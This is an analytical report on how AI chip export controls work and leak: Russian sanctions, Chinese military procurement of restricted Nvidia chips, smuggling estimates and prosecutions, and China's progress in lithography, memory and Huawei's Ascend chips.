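The thresholds differ only slightly, which would be little help to a buyer who wanted thousands of data-centre chips. Differences over destinations could matter more. In June 2026 Britain extended an open licence, which lets registered exporters ship without applying each time, to South Korea, Singapore, Chile and Uruguay. According to National Law Review's *The UK’s New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026), the government had reviewed its past decisions and found that it consistently approved exports to these countries. Five months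 later the United States introduced its licence requirement for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore, because of the risk of diversion there.

The British licence excludes some items, and an American chip would still need American permission to move from London to Singapore. But the two governments have reached opposite conclusions about buyers in Singapore, and a smuggler would choose the route with less official scrutiny.

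Renting chips remotely is a larger loophole. The European 500-series entries apply only when a chip leaves the EU, so they do not cover a chip in Frankfurt that serves a customer in Shanghai. To stop such a contract, European officials would have to rely on the new American data-centre rule, which covers Frankfurt as well as Malaysia.

Some Wassenaar members may also stay out of the "minus one" approach because they are on good terms with Russia. India, for example, has not joined the sanctions on Russia.

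### The ban on sales to Russia

A European company can apply for a licence to sell a listed chip to China, but selling it to a buyer in Russia is illegal, apart from narrow exceptions. The EU's sanctions regulation forbids the sale, supply or transfer of any item on the dual-use list to anyone in Russia or for use there, so the ban covers each new entry from the day it takes effect. Russia may have kept data-centre chips off the Wassenaar list, but that did not preserve its access to them.

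A second list, in Annex VII of the sanctions regulation, covers goods that are too ordinary for the dual-use list but could help Russia's armed forces or industry. If the EU relaxes an entry on the dual-use list, as it did in November for underwater cameras, the Annex VII restrictions still apply.

The EU, the United States, Britain and Japan have also agreed on about fifty customs codes for the goods Russia needs most for its weapons. The first four codes cover integrated circuits of any speed, from the processor in a washing machine to an H100. This broad coverage is useful because Russian missiles and drones mostly contain cheap commercial parts, but it also makes enforcement much harder because factories ship billions of such parts.

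The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of these battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 per cent below their level before the invasion. Most came through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, said that reports of controlled items reaching Russia, if true, would highlight persistent weaknesses in the EU's controls, which it blamed on a lack of coordination among member states.

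Governments have responded by looking further along the supply chain. Since 13 May 2026 Britain has been able to require a licence for sanctioned goods going to a country that is not under sanctions, if officials see a risk of diversion. Mondaq's *UK Introduces Sanctions End‑Use Controls* (2026) notes that the requirement applies only after officials warn the exporter, so it depends on them spotting the shipment first. In late November 2026 the EU put 15 more Russian organisations under stricter export restrictions and removed one that had given "credible assurances" about its trade, as The Brussels Times' *Russia’s military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* reported.

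### Russia's supercomputers and AI chips

Russia entered the war with little computing power. It had seven machines in the TOP500 of November 2021, with a combined speed of about 74 petaFLOPS, or about a thirtieth of the speed of China's LineShine today. The largest three belonged to the internet company Yandex and two more to Sberbank, the state-controlled bank. All five ran on Nvidia chips.

Yandex's three machines contained about 3,800 A100s. The machines were separate, but if they had worked together at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would have needed about five months to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. In 2022 Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters that it had trained on 800 A100s over 65 days, using far less text than developers use today.

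Russia could not replace these chips from its own factories. Russian companies that designed server processors, including Elbrus and Baikal chips, depended on TSMC, which stopped supplying them after the invasion. The most advanced Russian plant, Mikron, works at about 90 nanometres, a technology that leading foundries introduced in the early 2000s. In 2023 Herman Gref, the head of Sberbank, said that graphics processors were the hardest equipment to replace.

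Estimates of how many AI chips Russia has imported since then are largely guesswork. In the best-documented case, trade records published by Bloomberg in October 2024 show that Shreya Life Sciences, an Indian pharmaceutical company, exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year for about $300 million. This server model holds eight of the strongest AI chips from Nvidia or AMD. The price of about $270,000 each is plausible for complete servers.

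If every server was full, the shipment contained almost 8,900 chips. If these were H100s, they could train the same 70-billion-parameter model in about three weeks. In five months, one trading company could have given Russia several times the computing power of Yandex's three machines. Customs records do not show who uses the servers now or whether they all work. No later case of this size has become public, but Russia could have bought either very few or many more servers through less visible channels.

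The country's military computing is even harder to assess. The nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov builds its own supercomputers and does not submit them to the TOP500. It has also bought Western machines. In 1998 a Russian subsidiary of IBM pleaded guilty to selling computers to the laboratory without a licence and paid $8.5 million. Russia's existing warheads, like American ones, would still work despite a shortage of new computers.

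### What the shortage has done to Russian military AI

The clearest evidence about Russia's military AI comes from the wreckage of its weapons. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, which it said could find and choose targets by itself. The drone's computer was a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for robots.

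Nvidia advertises up to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the fastest Orin, or about half that without the speedup from skipping zeros. The lower figure gives a TPP of about 1,100. The lowest threshold in both the American and the European chip entries is 1,600, so neither entry stops a Chinese company from buying the module. Only the sanctions on Russia forbid shipping it on to Russia.

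A single eight-chip server is enough to train a vision model of the size used on such a drone, probably within days, so a national shortage of AI chips would hardly affect this work. Ukraine has an interest in pointing out Western parts in Russian weapons, but other investigators have also found Nvidia modules in Russian drones. These finds prove that some modules get through, but they don't show how many drones Russia would have built, or at what price, if it could have ordered parts freely.

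A chip shortage should hinder work on large language models most, and Russian companies show signs of this. T-Bank, a large online bank, built its models on Qwen, a family of freely downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. At the end of 2024, President Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. An army can also build on downloadable models instead of training its own from scratch.

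Factors other than sanctions have also held Russia back. Its digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 computer specialists, a tenth of the total, had left the country that year. Russian AI companies also had far less money than American or Chinese ones before the war. Nobody outside the Russian government can separate the effects of these factors from those of the chip shortage, and no public study has measured how much the shortage has harmed the armed forces.

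## How restricted chips still reach Chinese military buyers

Chinese military units post many of their purchasing notices online, sometimes naming the exact Nvidia model they want. These notices are the main public evidence that American AI chips reach the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The units can be this open because only American law restricts the purchases. Chinese law did not forbid anyone to buy or use the chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* notes.

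### What a purchasing notice proves

The buyer first publishes a tender, which describes the goods and invites companies to bid. It later publishes an award, which names the winning company and the price. The tender shows that a unit wanted a chip and the award shows that a company promised to supply it, but neither proves that the chip arrived.

An award is the better evidence, because Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before they name the winner, according to Reuters. Even so, the public record often ends with the award. In 2022 Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an Nvidia partner, won a 780,000 yuan (about $117,000) contract to supply processors to a military cyber unit in Guangdong. Records do not show whether it delivered them, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Two years later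 the US Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernisation, which suggests that at least some of its deals went through.

Restricted chips found in China may have entered the country legally. Reuters found in 2024 that ten Chinese organisations, including a state aviation research centre, had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips after the United States tightened its rules in November 2023. Reuters could not tell whether the eleven little-known sellers had used older stock, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*.

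Counts of tender notices can be too high or too low. A unit whose tender fails may publish it again, so two notices can refer to one server that was never delivered. Secret purchases never appear, and some sensitive buyers conceal their names.

### What military units asked for

In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The academy had been on the Entity List since 1997. In 2024 C4ADS, a Washington group that traces illicit networks, searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for The New York Times and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips since October 2022. The Times linked such purchases to research on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters, according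 to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*.

The most detailed study, John Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), analyses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Costello, a former White House cyber official, works for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. More than 540 of the records name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

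Only some of these records are evidence that the chip controls failed. Some of the 177 A100 records may predate the October 2022 rule. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year or so when Nvidia could sell that chip in China without a licence, although a sale to the army might still have needed one. The 58 H100 records are stronger evidence, because the United States has restricted the H100 almost since it went on sale.

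Costello told The New York Times (*Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, 2026) that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is too strong, because the records show only that suppliers promised to deliver and don't confirm that they did. But it would be very surprising if none of these suppliers had delivered, especially since the same kinds of buyers kept returning to the market for six years.

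The largest contract in the study is worth 396 million yuan, or roughly $55 million. The National University of Defense Technology, which built the Tianhe supercomputers, awarded it to the distributor Digital China for a cluster of 474 nodes. If each node held eight AI chips, the cluster would have almost 3,800. Eight H100s per node is unlikely, because the contract averages about $116,000 a node and an American manufacturer sold H100 servers for about $281,000 each in a recent smuggling case. The university probably ordered older chips, fewer chips per node, or some nodes with no AI chips.

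*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. In later work that extends into 2026, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware. Most of the units that wanted American computing power tried to buy chips outright, and a few asked to rent them.

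| Military buyer | Hardware requested | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber unit in Beijing, January 2024 | Four servers with A100s | Running the password-cracking program hashcat | The New York Times |
| PLA unit, July 2024 | Rented supercomputer time, with V100s or A100s available | Not described | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Research laboratory, May 2025 | Sixteen H100s | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models | McFaul and Bresnick |
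| PLA unit, July 2025 | One server with H20s | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" | McFaul and Bresnick |

All four are requests, so they don't show whether the units got what they wanted. McFaul and Bresnick accept that such documents cannot reveal how widely the PLA uses American chips. They also found many requests that required domestic technology.

The controls did cause trouble for some buyers. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which the United States listed in 2019, failed to complete some tenders for American AI hardware after the 2022 and 2023 rules and had to reissue them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that military buyers took about a year to adapt, lowering some of their technical requirements and finding new suppliers.

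### Universities with military ties

Many of the buyers named in public procurement awards are universities, which makes the military connection harder to judge. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and the United States put it on the Entity List in 2001. In October 2026 it bought two Nvidia H200 chips for 874,700 yuan ($123,000), according to a Reuters review of 26 procurement and corporate records. The purchase shows that a blacklisted institution can get one of Nvidia's better chips, but it is weak evidence of weapons work because the chips were for the university's management school.

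The university's cybersecurity school, a more worrying customer, awarded two seven-month contracts in January for access to servers with eight H200s each. The servers were for adapting AI models and training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, almost exactly what the management school later paid for one chip. A laboratory with a short project therefore has a strong financial reason to rent.

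In April another of Northwestern Polytechnical's institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services to simulate structures and fluids, which required at least 24 A100s. Engineers use such simulations for airframes and missiles, but also for bridges and wind turbines. Reuters found that other universities had also bought restricted chips. Beihang University, which does research for military aviation and space programmes, bought four A800s the same month.

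A separate Bloomberg review found at least seven universities that support the armed forces or defence industry and had sought access to H200s. It also identified more than 25 universities and laboratories with military links that were using or seeking older Nvidia chips, according to Thubron in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. The records often concerned a single server with eight chips.

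C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* gives the smallest count. In contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Several of the examples have weak military links. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely, but had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS notes that the university has supplied a state-owned ship-design institute. C4ADS (2026) argues that its figures are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

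The National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which the United States listed together with the Shenzhen centre in 2021, has also continued to seek Nvidia products. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes an award for RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers. Both are small purchases for a supercomputing centre, and an award does not prove that the centre received the products, as the title claims. Under the footnote 4 rule, however, a foreign supplier that knew the buyer's identity would normally need an American licence even for the desktop computers.

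### Resellers, domestic brands and rented servers

Costello counted 374 companies in the supply network, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee that existed only to bid for a single blacklisted buyer. One supplier had traded food before it turned to AI chips. Nvidia does not appear as the seller in these deals, and WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia or other American companies knew about them.

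Some suppliers are listed as Nvidia partners. The Wire China compared Nvidia's directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won contracts since 2022 from military-linked buyers, most of which are on the Entity List. Not every contract included Nvidia products, and the average contract was worth only about $250,000. Nvidia replied that companies are free to join the network and that membership does not mean they receive its products.

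A small chip order can also go unnoticed in a larger purchase. In late 2022, a military signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing included four Nvidia workstations in a contract for building work. Other units wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from PLA-approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur. On paper, buying these servers complies with the policy of buying Chinese.

Many chips pass through a third country before reaching these suppliers. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that moved through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The exporter in the United States sees a customer in Southeast Asia, even though the chips end up at a Chinese university that buys them from a reseller in its own province.

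Chinese military buyers can also rent AI chips inside China without taking delivery of them. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a framework contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on AI chips to Paratera, a listed Chinese company that sells computing power. Reuters found an offer of H800s to another Chinese institution at 10 yuan per chip-hour. At that rate, the contract would pay for almost 230 chips running around the clock for a year. The chips stay in a commercial data centre, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The new American rules on renting abroad do not help much either, because the chips and the customer are both already in China.

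### How many chips smugglers move

The chips in the university records are a tiny part of the trade. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converts each chip model into H100s by its 8-bit speed. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

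Epoch AI reached this number by combining two estimates. For the first, it listed court cases and press reports about chips that had gone missing on their way to legitimate customers. It reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

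Most of the uncertainty comes from undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that outsiders have detected between 10 and 80 per cent of all smuggling, and has to rely on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud for its middle value of 25 per cent. The known cases, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, are also uncertain. Two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of that total, and Megaspeed denies that it sent chips to China illegally.

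Earlier estimates were lower than Epoch AI's but overlap with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a middle estimate of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended that work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were recent models. Both later estimates build on the CNAS model, so the three are not independent.

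China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At $281,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 91,000 H100s. A sixfold gap is hard to explain by the innocent reasons two countries' trade figures often disagree, such as how they treat goods in transit.

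Chinese developers are also planning for a large supply of chips. In November 2026 Reuters identified projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that were designed around restricted Nvidia chips, according to NDTV's *$3 Billion In Chinese AI Projects At Risk After Nvidia CEO Resigns*. The sum includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects may never get their chips, so it measures developers' expectations better than imports.

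### What prosecutors have found

American prosecutors have brought several large cases in the past year or so.

| Defendants | Alleged or admitted trade | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu and Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempts | Not given here | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| Three people linked to Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers ordered, at least $510 million sent to China | Southeast Asia | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
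| Stanley Yi Zheng and two others | Chips worth millions of dollars sought | Thailand | Charged in March 2026 |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | Charged in October 2026 |

The sums announced in smuggling cases can exceed the value of the chips that reached China. Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" the $160 million of chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from that case as having arrived. MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* (2026) likewise describes chips that the defendants allegedly tried to buy from a California company.

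The largest case by far involves the American server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Prosecutors say the three men had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion worth of servers and sent many of them on to China. The defendants used false documents and set up fake equipment for audits, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro itself does not face charges.

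The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect the real ones (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea considerably strengthens the allegation behind half of Epoch AI's documented total. The dummy servers also show that inspections are weak when an officer looks at equipment without testing it.

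The H100 price used above comes from Lui's case. Prosecutors say Lui bought 27 servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. The servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, which did not then need American licences for such purchases. The November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement for both countries.

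### Why stopping bulk smuggling would not stop small purchases

These estimates and cases don't show how many smuggled chips the PLA uses. Commercial companies probably get most of them, since they need the most computing power. For example, one broker in Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order for an electrical appliance maker.

Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, or about 32 an hour. C4ADS found 56 chips in six and a half months of university contracts, fewer than would be smuggled in two hours at that rate. Even if enforcement stopped 99 per cent of the trade, the remaining 2,800 chips a year would fill 350 eight-chip servers. That would be far too few for a leading AI company but enough for many military laboratories.

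Bulk smuggling is also easier to detect. A shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs a front company with a plausible data centre, and it leaves traces in customs statistics and electricity bills. The appliance maker's order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site. A reseller who takes eight chips to a university in Xi'an doesn't attract that attention. Before reaching the university, the chips may have changed hands several times inside China, where American officials cannot seize them and the seller has broken no local law.

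Judging by reported prices, small buyers do not seem to pay much extra. Shenzhen University bought three H100s in September 2026 for about $36,000 each, according to Reuters. Lui allegedly paid about $35,000 per chip, including a share of the server's price, assuming each server held eight chips. H100 prices outside China may have fallen since then, so the true premium could be larger. Even at twice the American price, sixteen H100s would cost a military laboratory little more than $1 million.

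Legal imports add to the supply. China has large numbers of A800s, H800s and H20s from the periods when Nvidia could sell them there, and it now has some licensed H200s. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could help locate chips that Nvidia sells in future, but not an A100 that has been in a Chinese data centre since 2021.

### Whether a few dozen chips matter

Nvidia calls the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far above anything in the procurement records. He also said China has more than enough domestic chips for every military use, "with millions to spare". Jensen Huang has argued that the Chinese military would not trust American chips.

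Analysts cited by Thubron answer that a laboratory does not need a giant cluster to adapt a freely available model for military research, cyber operations or autonomous weapons. The arithmetic supports them for that kind of work. Take the sixteen H100s that the PLA laboratory requested in May 2025, running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed:

Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 billion tokens of new text: about 8 days

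Training the same model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens: about 32 years

Nvidia is therefore right that such a laboratory could not build its own leading model, but the laboratory would have little reason to try if it could download one.

Running a large model takes only one server. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes three PLA requests for at least eight H20s for a system that could run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model at 8 bits per parameter. Eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes, which is too little, and this is apparently why the units chose the cheaper H20.

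A small purchase is also enough for password cracking. If each of the four servers that the Beijing cyber unit wanted held eight A100s, the 32 chips would crack weak passwords much faster than ordinary processors.

"A few dozen" also favours Nvidia's side of the argument, because it probably understates the number of chips. The defence university's 474-node order alone could have included hundreds or thousands, and any secret purchases would add to the total in public records.

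Nvidia's point about domestic chips is harder to answer, because military units have asked for Huawei chips by name. If those chips can do the same laboratory work, losing access to Nvidia's would do the PLA little harm. But the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in November 2026 that Chinese AI chips still trail those from Nvidia and AMD, and that China is trying to evade the controls to get the better ones, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

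The buyers' behaviour offers some support for the commission's view. Military units kept asking for Nvidia chips after Washington had banned them and Beijing had told the units to buy Chinese ones. The New York Times notes that a few may have wanted the chips to look for weaknesses or copy the design. Others may have had software that already ran on Nvidia hardware, in which case switching would take some months of programming but would not prevent them from doing the work.

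## Chinese-made chips and the controls on making them

Nvidia's claim that China has domestic chips "with millions to spare" bears on the weak point of any chip control, which is that an export licence matters only when a chip crosses a border. If a factory in Shanghai could make large numbers of chips as good as Nvidia's, a Chinese weapons laboratory would not need to smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or get American permission. In Goodman and his colleagues' terms, domestic production raises the computing power a buyer can get despite the controls.

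The United States therefore also restricts what Chinese companies need to produce advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) describes production inside China as "another means to obtain" them. A Chinese designer needs high-bandwidth memory and a factory that can make its processor. It can use a factory in China, which needs foreign machines, or a foreign foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. American rules now cover the machines, the memory and the foundries.

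### Lithography and other tools

Chip factories print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask onto coated silicon. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be:

finest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process. With k at 0.28, near its practical minimum, the two main kinds of advanced machine compare as follows:

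Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV): 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = about 40 nanometres

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV): 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = about 11 nanometres

A "7-nanometre" process, despite its name, has metal lines about 20 nanometres wide. An EUV machine can print them in one exposure. A factory with only DUV machines has to print the pattern in several passes, which takes longer and makes misalignment more likely. SMIC, China's largest foundry, works this way. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers call this "carving".

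ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines. It has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019. American companies are strong in other tools, such as those that etch silicon or inspect it for faults, and the October 2022 rule restricted sales of these tools to China. Dutch and Japanese companies could have taken over some of the lost sales, so the US government pressed the Netherlands and Japan to impose controls too.

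Since July 2023, Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, coating and etching. The Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion DUV machines that September and for two older models a year later. Neither country's rules name China as the target. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to many foreign-made tools that depend on American technology. It exempted tools shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with comparable controls, so those governments still decide on their own companies' exports.

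The tool controls have worked slowly, since a factory can keep using the machines it already has. Chinese companies also bought heavily where the rules allowed. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that these companies spent $38 billion with the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that China responded to the controls by funding its own toolmakers and building more factories.

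The gap in EUV is the hardest to close. Analysts cited by World Journal think China will need at least ten years to match existing machines, and the most pessimistic say fifty. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light, though it had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to large-scale production.

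### High-bandwidth memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make almost all high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. The December 2024 rule requires a licence to export to China any stack that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical HBM3 stack transfers 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres, which puts it at almost four times the limit.

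The government announced the rule on 2 December, and companies had to comply with the memory control from 31 December. Chinese buyers had expected it for months and had been stockpiling. The control also does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, such as the 96 gigabytes in each H20 that Nvidia sold in China.

No Chinese company yet makes this memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The closest is CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary working memory. It has sent samples of the newer HBM3E generation to Chinese chip designers and plans limited production by the end of 2026. Only 20 to 30 per cent of its stacks work, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

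A packaging plant in Shanghai should add capacity for about 30,000 units a month. If a unit is one finished 24-gigabyte memory stack, a year's output would equip about 77,000 of Huawei's current Ascend 950PR cards, which carry 112 gigabytes each. Huawei reportedly wants to produce about 750,000 of these chips in 2026. The company says it designs its own memory but does not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its supply comes from old stock and how much it can replace.

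### Foundries and disguised customers

A Chinese designer can avoid the shortage of tools at home if a foreign foundry makes its chips. American rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. In October 2024, the Canadian company TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die (a piece of processor silicon) made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently produced it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. CSIS later estimated that Huawei had obtained more than two million such dies, enough for up to a million of its stronger 910C chips, which use two each.

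Foundries have difficulty spotting such orders, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains. A contract may forbid the foundry to study the customer's design, and even an engineer who reads the design file may struggle to tell how fast the finished chip will be. A customer can also order modest dies and have another company join them into a fast chip. The previous warning sign, a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, did not cover some chips above the 3A090 thresholds.

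The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by presuming that any processor a foundry makes on a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Phone processors typically fall below this limit, but an H100 has 80 billion. Foundries can check both the process and the transistor count without relying on the customer's claims about speed.

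In November 2026 the government narrowed the options for designers without approved or authorised status. According to Morrison Foerster, the change depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. It makes a repeat of the Sophgo case harder, but it cannot recover the dies Huawei already has.

### What Huawei and Cambricon produce

Huawei's Ascend chips have improved despite these controls, though less quickly than Nvidia's. The TPP figures below are calculated from published or estimated speeds. The speeds for the Ascend 960DT and Nvidia's VR200 come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

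| Chip | On sale | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,500 | 128 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | about 8,000 | 144 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | about 16,000 | 288 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 141 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 56,000 | 288 |
| Nvidia VR200 | Late 2026 | about 140,000 | 288 |

By this measure the 950 is worse than the 910C, and Huawei will not match the H100 of 2022 until the 960DT goes on sale. The gap in memory is smaller. Huawei plans to give the 960DT a bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes a second, twice the H200's and more than the B300's. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind. That is about right for memory, if Huawei delivers what it has announced, but it understates the gap in arithmetic.

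Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely:

| Who gave the figure | Year covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler of BIS, to Congress in June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 chips |
| People cited by World Journal | 2025 | About 750,000 chips |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies |
| People cited by World Journal | 2026 | About 1.5 million chips, half of them Ascend 950s |

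The estimates may differ partly because a 910C contains two dies, and reports do not always specify whether they count chips or dies. Kessler also had a reason to give a low number, since he was defending the controls. The figures for 2026 are plans, and the year is not over.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is another uncertainty. A simple model shows why it is low for large chips:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

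At 0.25 defects per square centimetre, about 78 per cent of one-square-centimetre dies would work, but only 19 per cent of dies measuring 6.65 square centimetres, the reported size of the 910B's. Designers can raise the yield above these estimates by switching off faulty parts of a chip. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached almost 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) gives no percentage for the newer 950PR, but says that SMIC still gets far fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC.

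A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, of which 32 would work at a yield of 40 per cent. At that yield, Huawei would need about 7,800 wafers a month even if all 1.5 million chips had two dies. World Journal puts China's output of advanced wafers in 2025 at about 30,000 a month. Phone processors and other companies' chips also use those wafers, but the comparison suggests that memory or packaging may limit Huawei at least as much as SMIC does. Chinese chipmakers hope to produce more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030, but the extra wafers would not help much without enough memory.

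Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs the Siyuan series, is smaller. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, including up to 300,000 of its best models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. Bloomberg put the yield of those two at about 20 per cent. Analysts usually rate the 590 at about 80 per cent of an A100's performance, which would give it a TPP of roughly 4,000.

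In November 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged that Chinese AI chips still trail Nvidia's and AMD's. It also found China behind in manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and software, according to *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). The commission called the resulting gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls on advanced chips".

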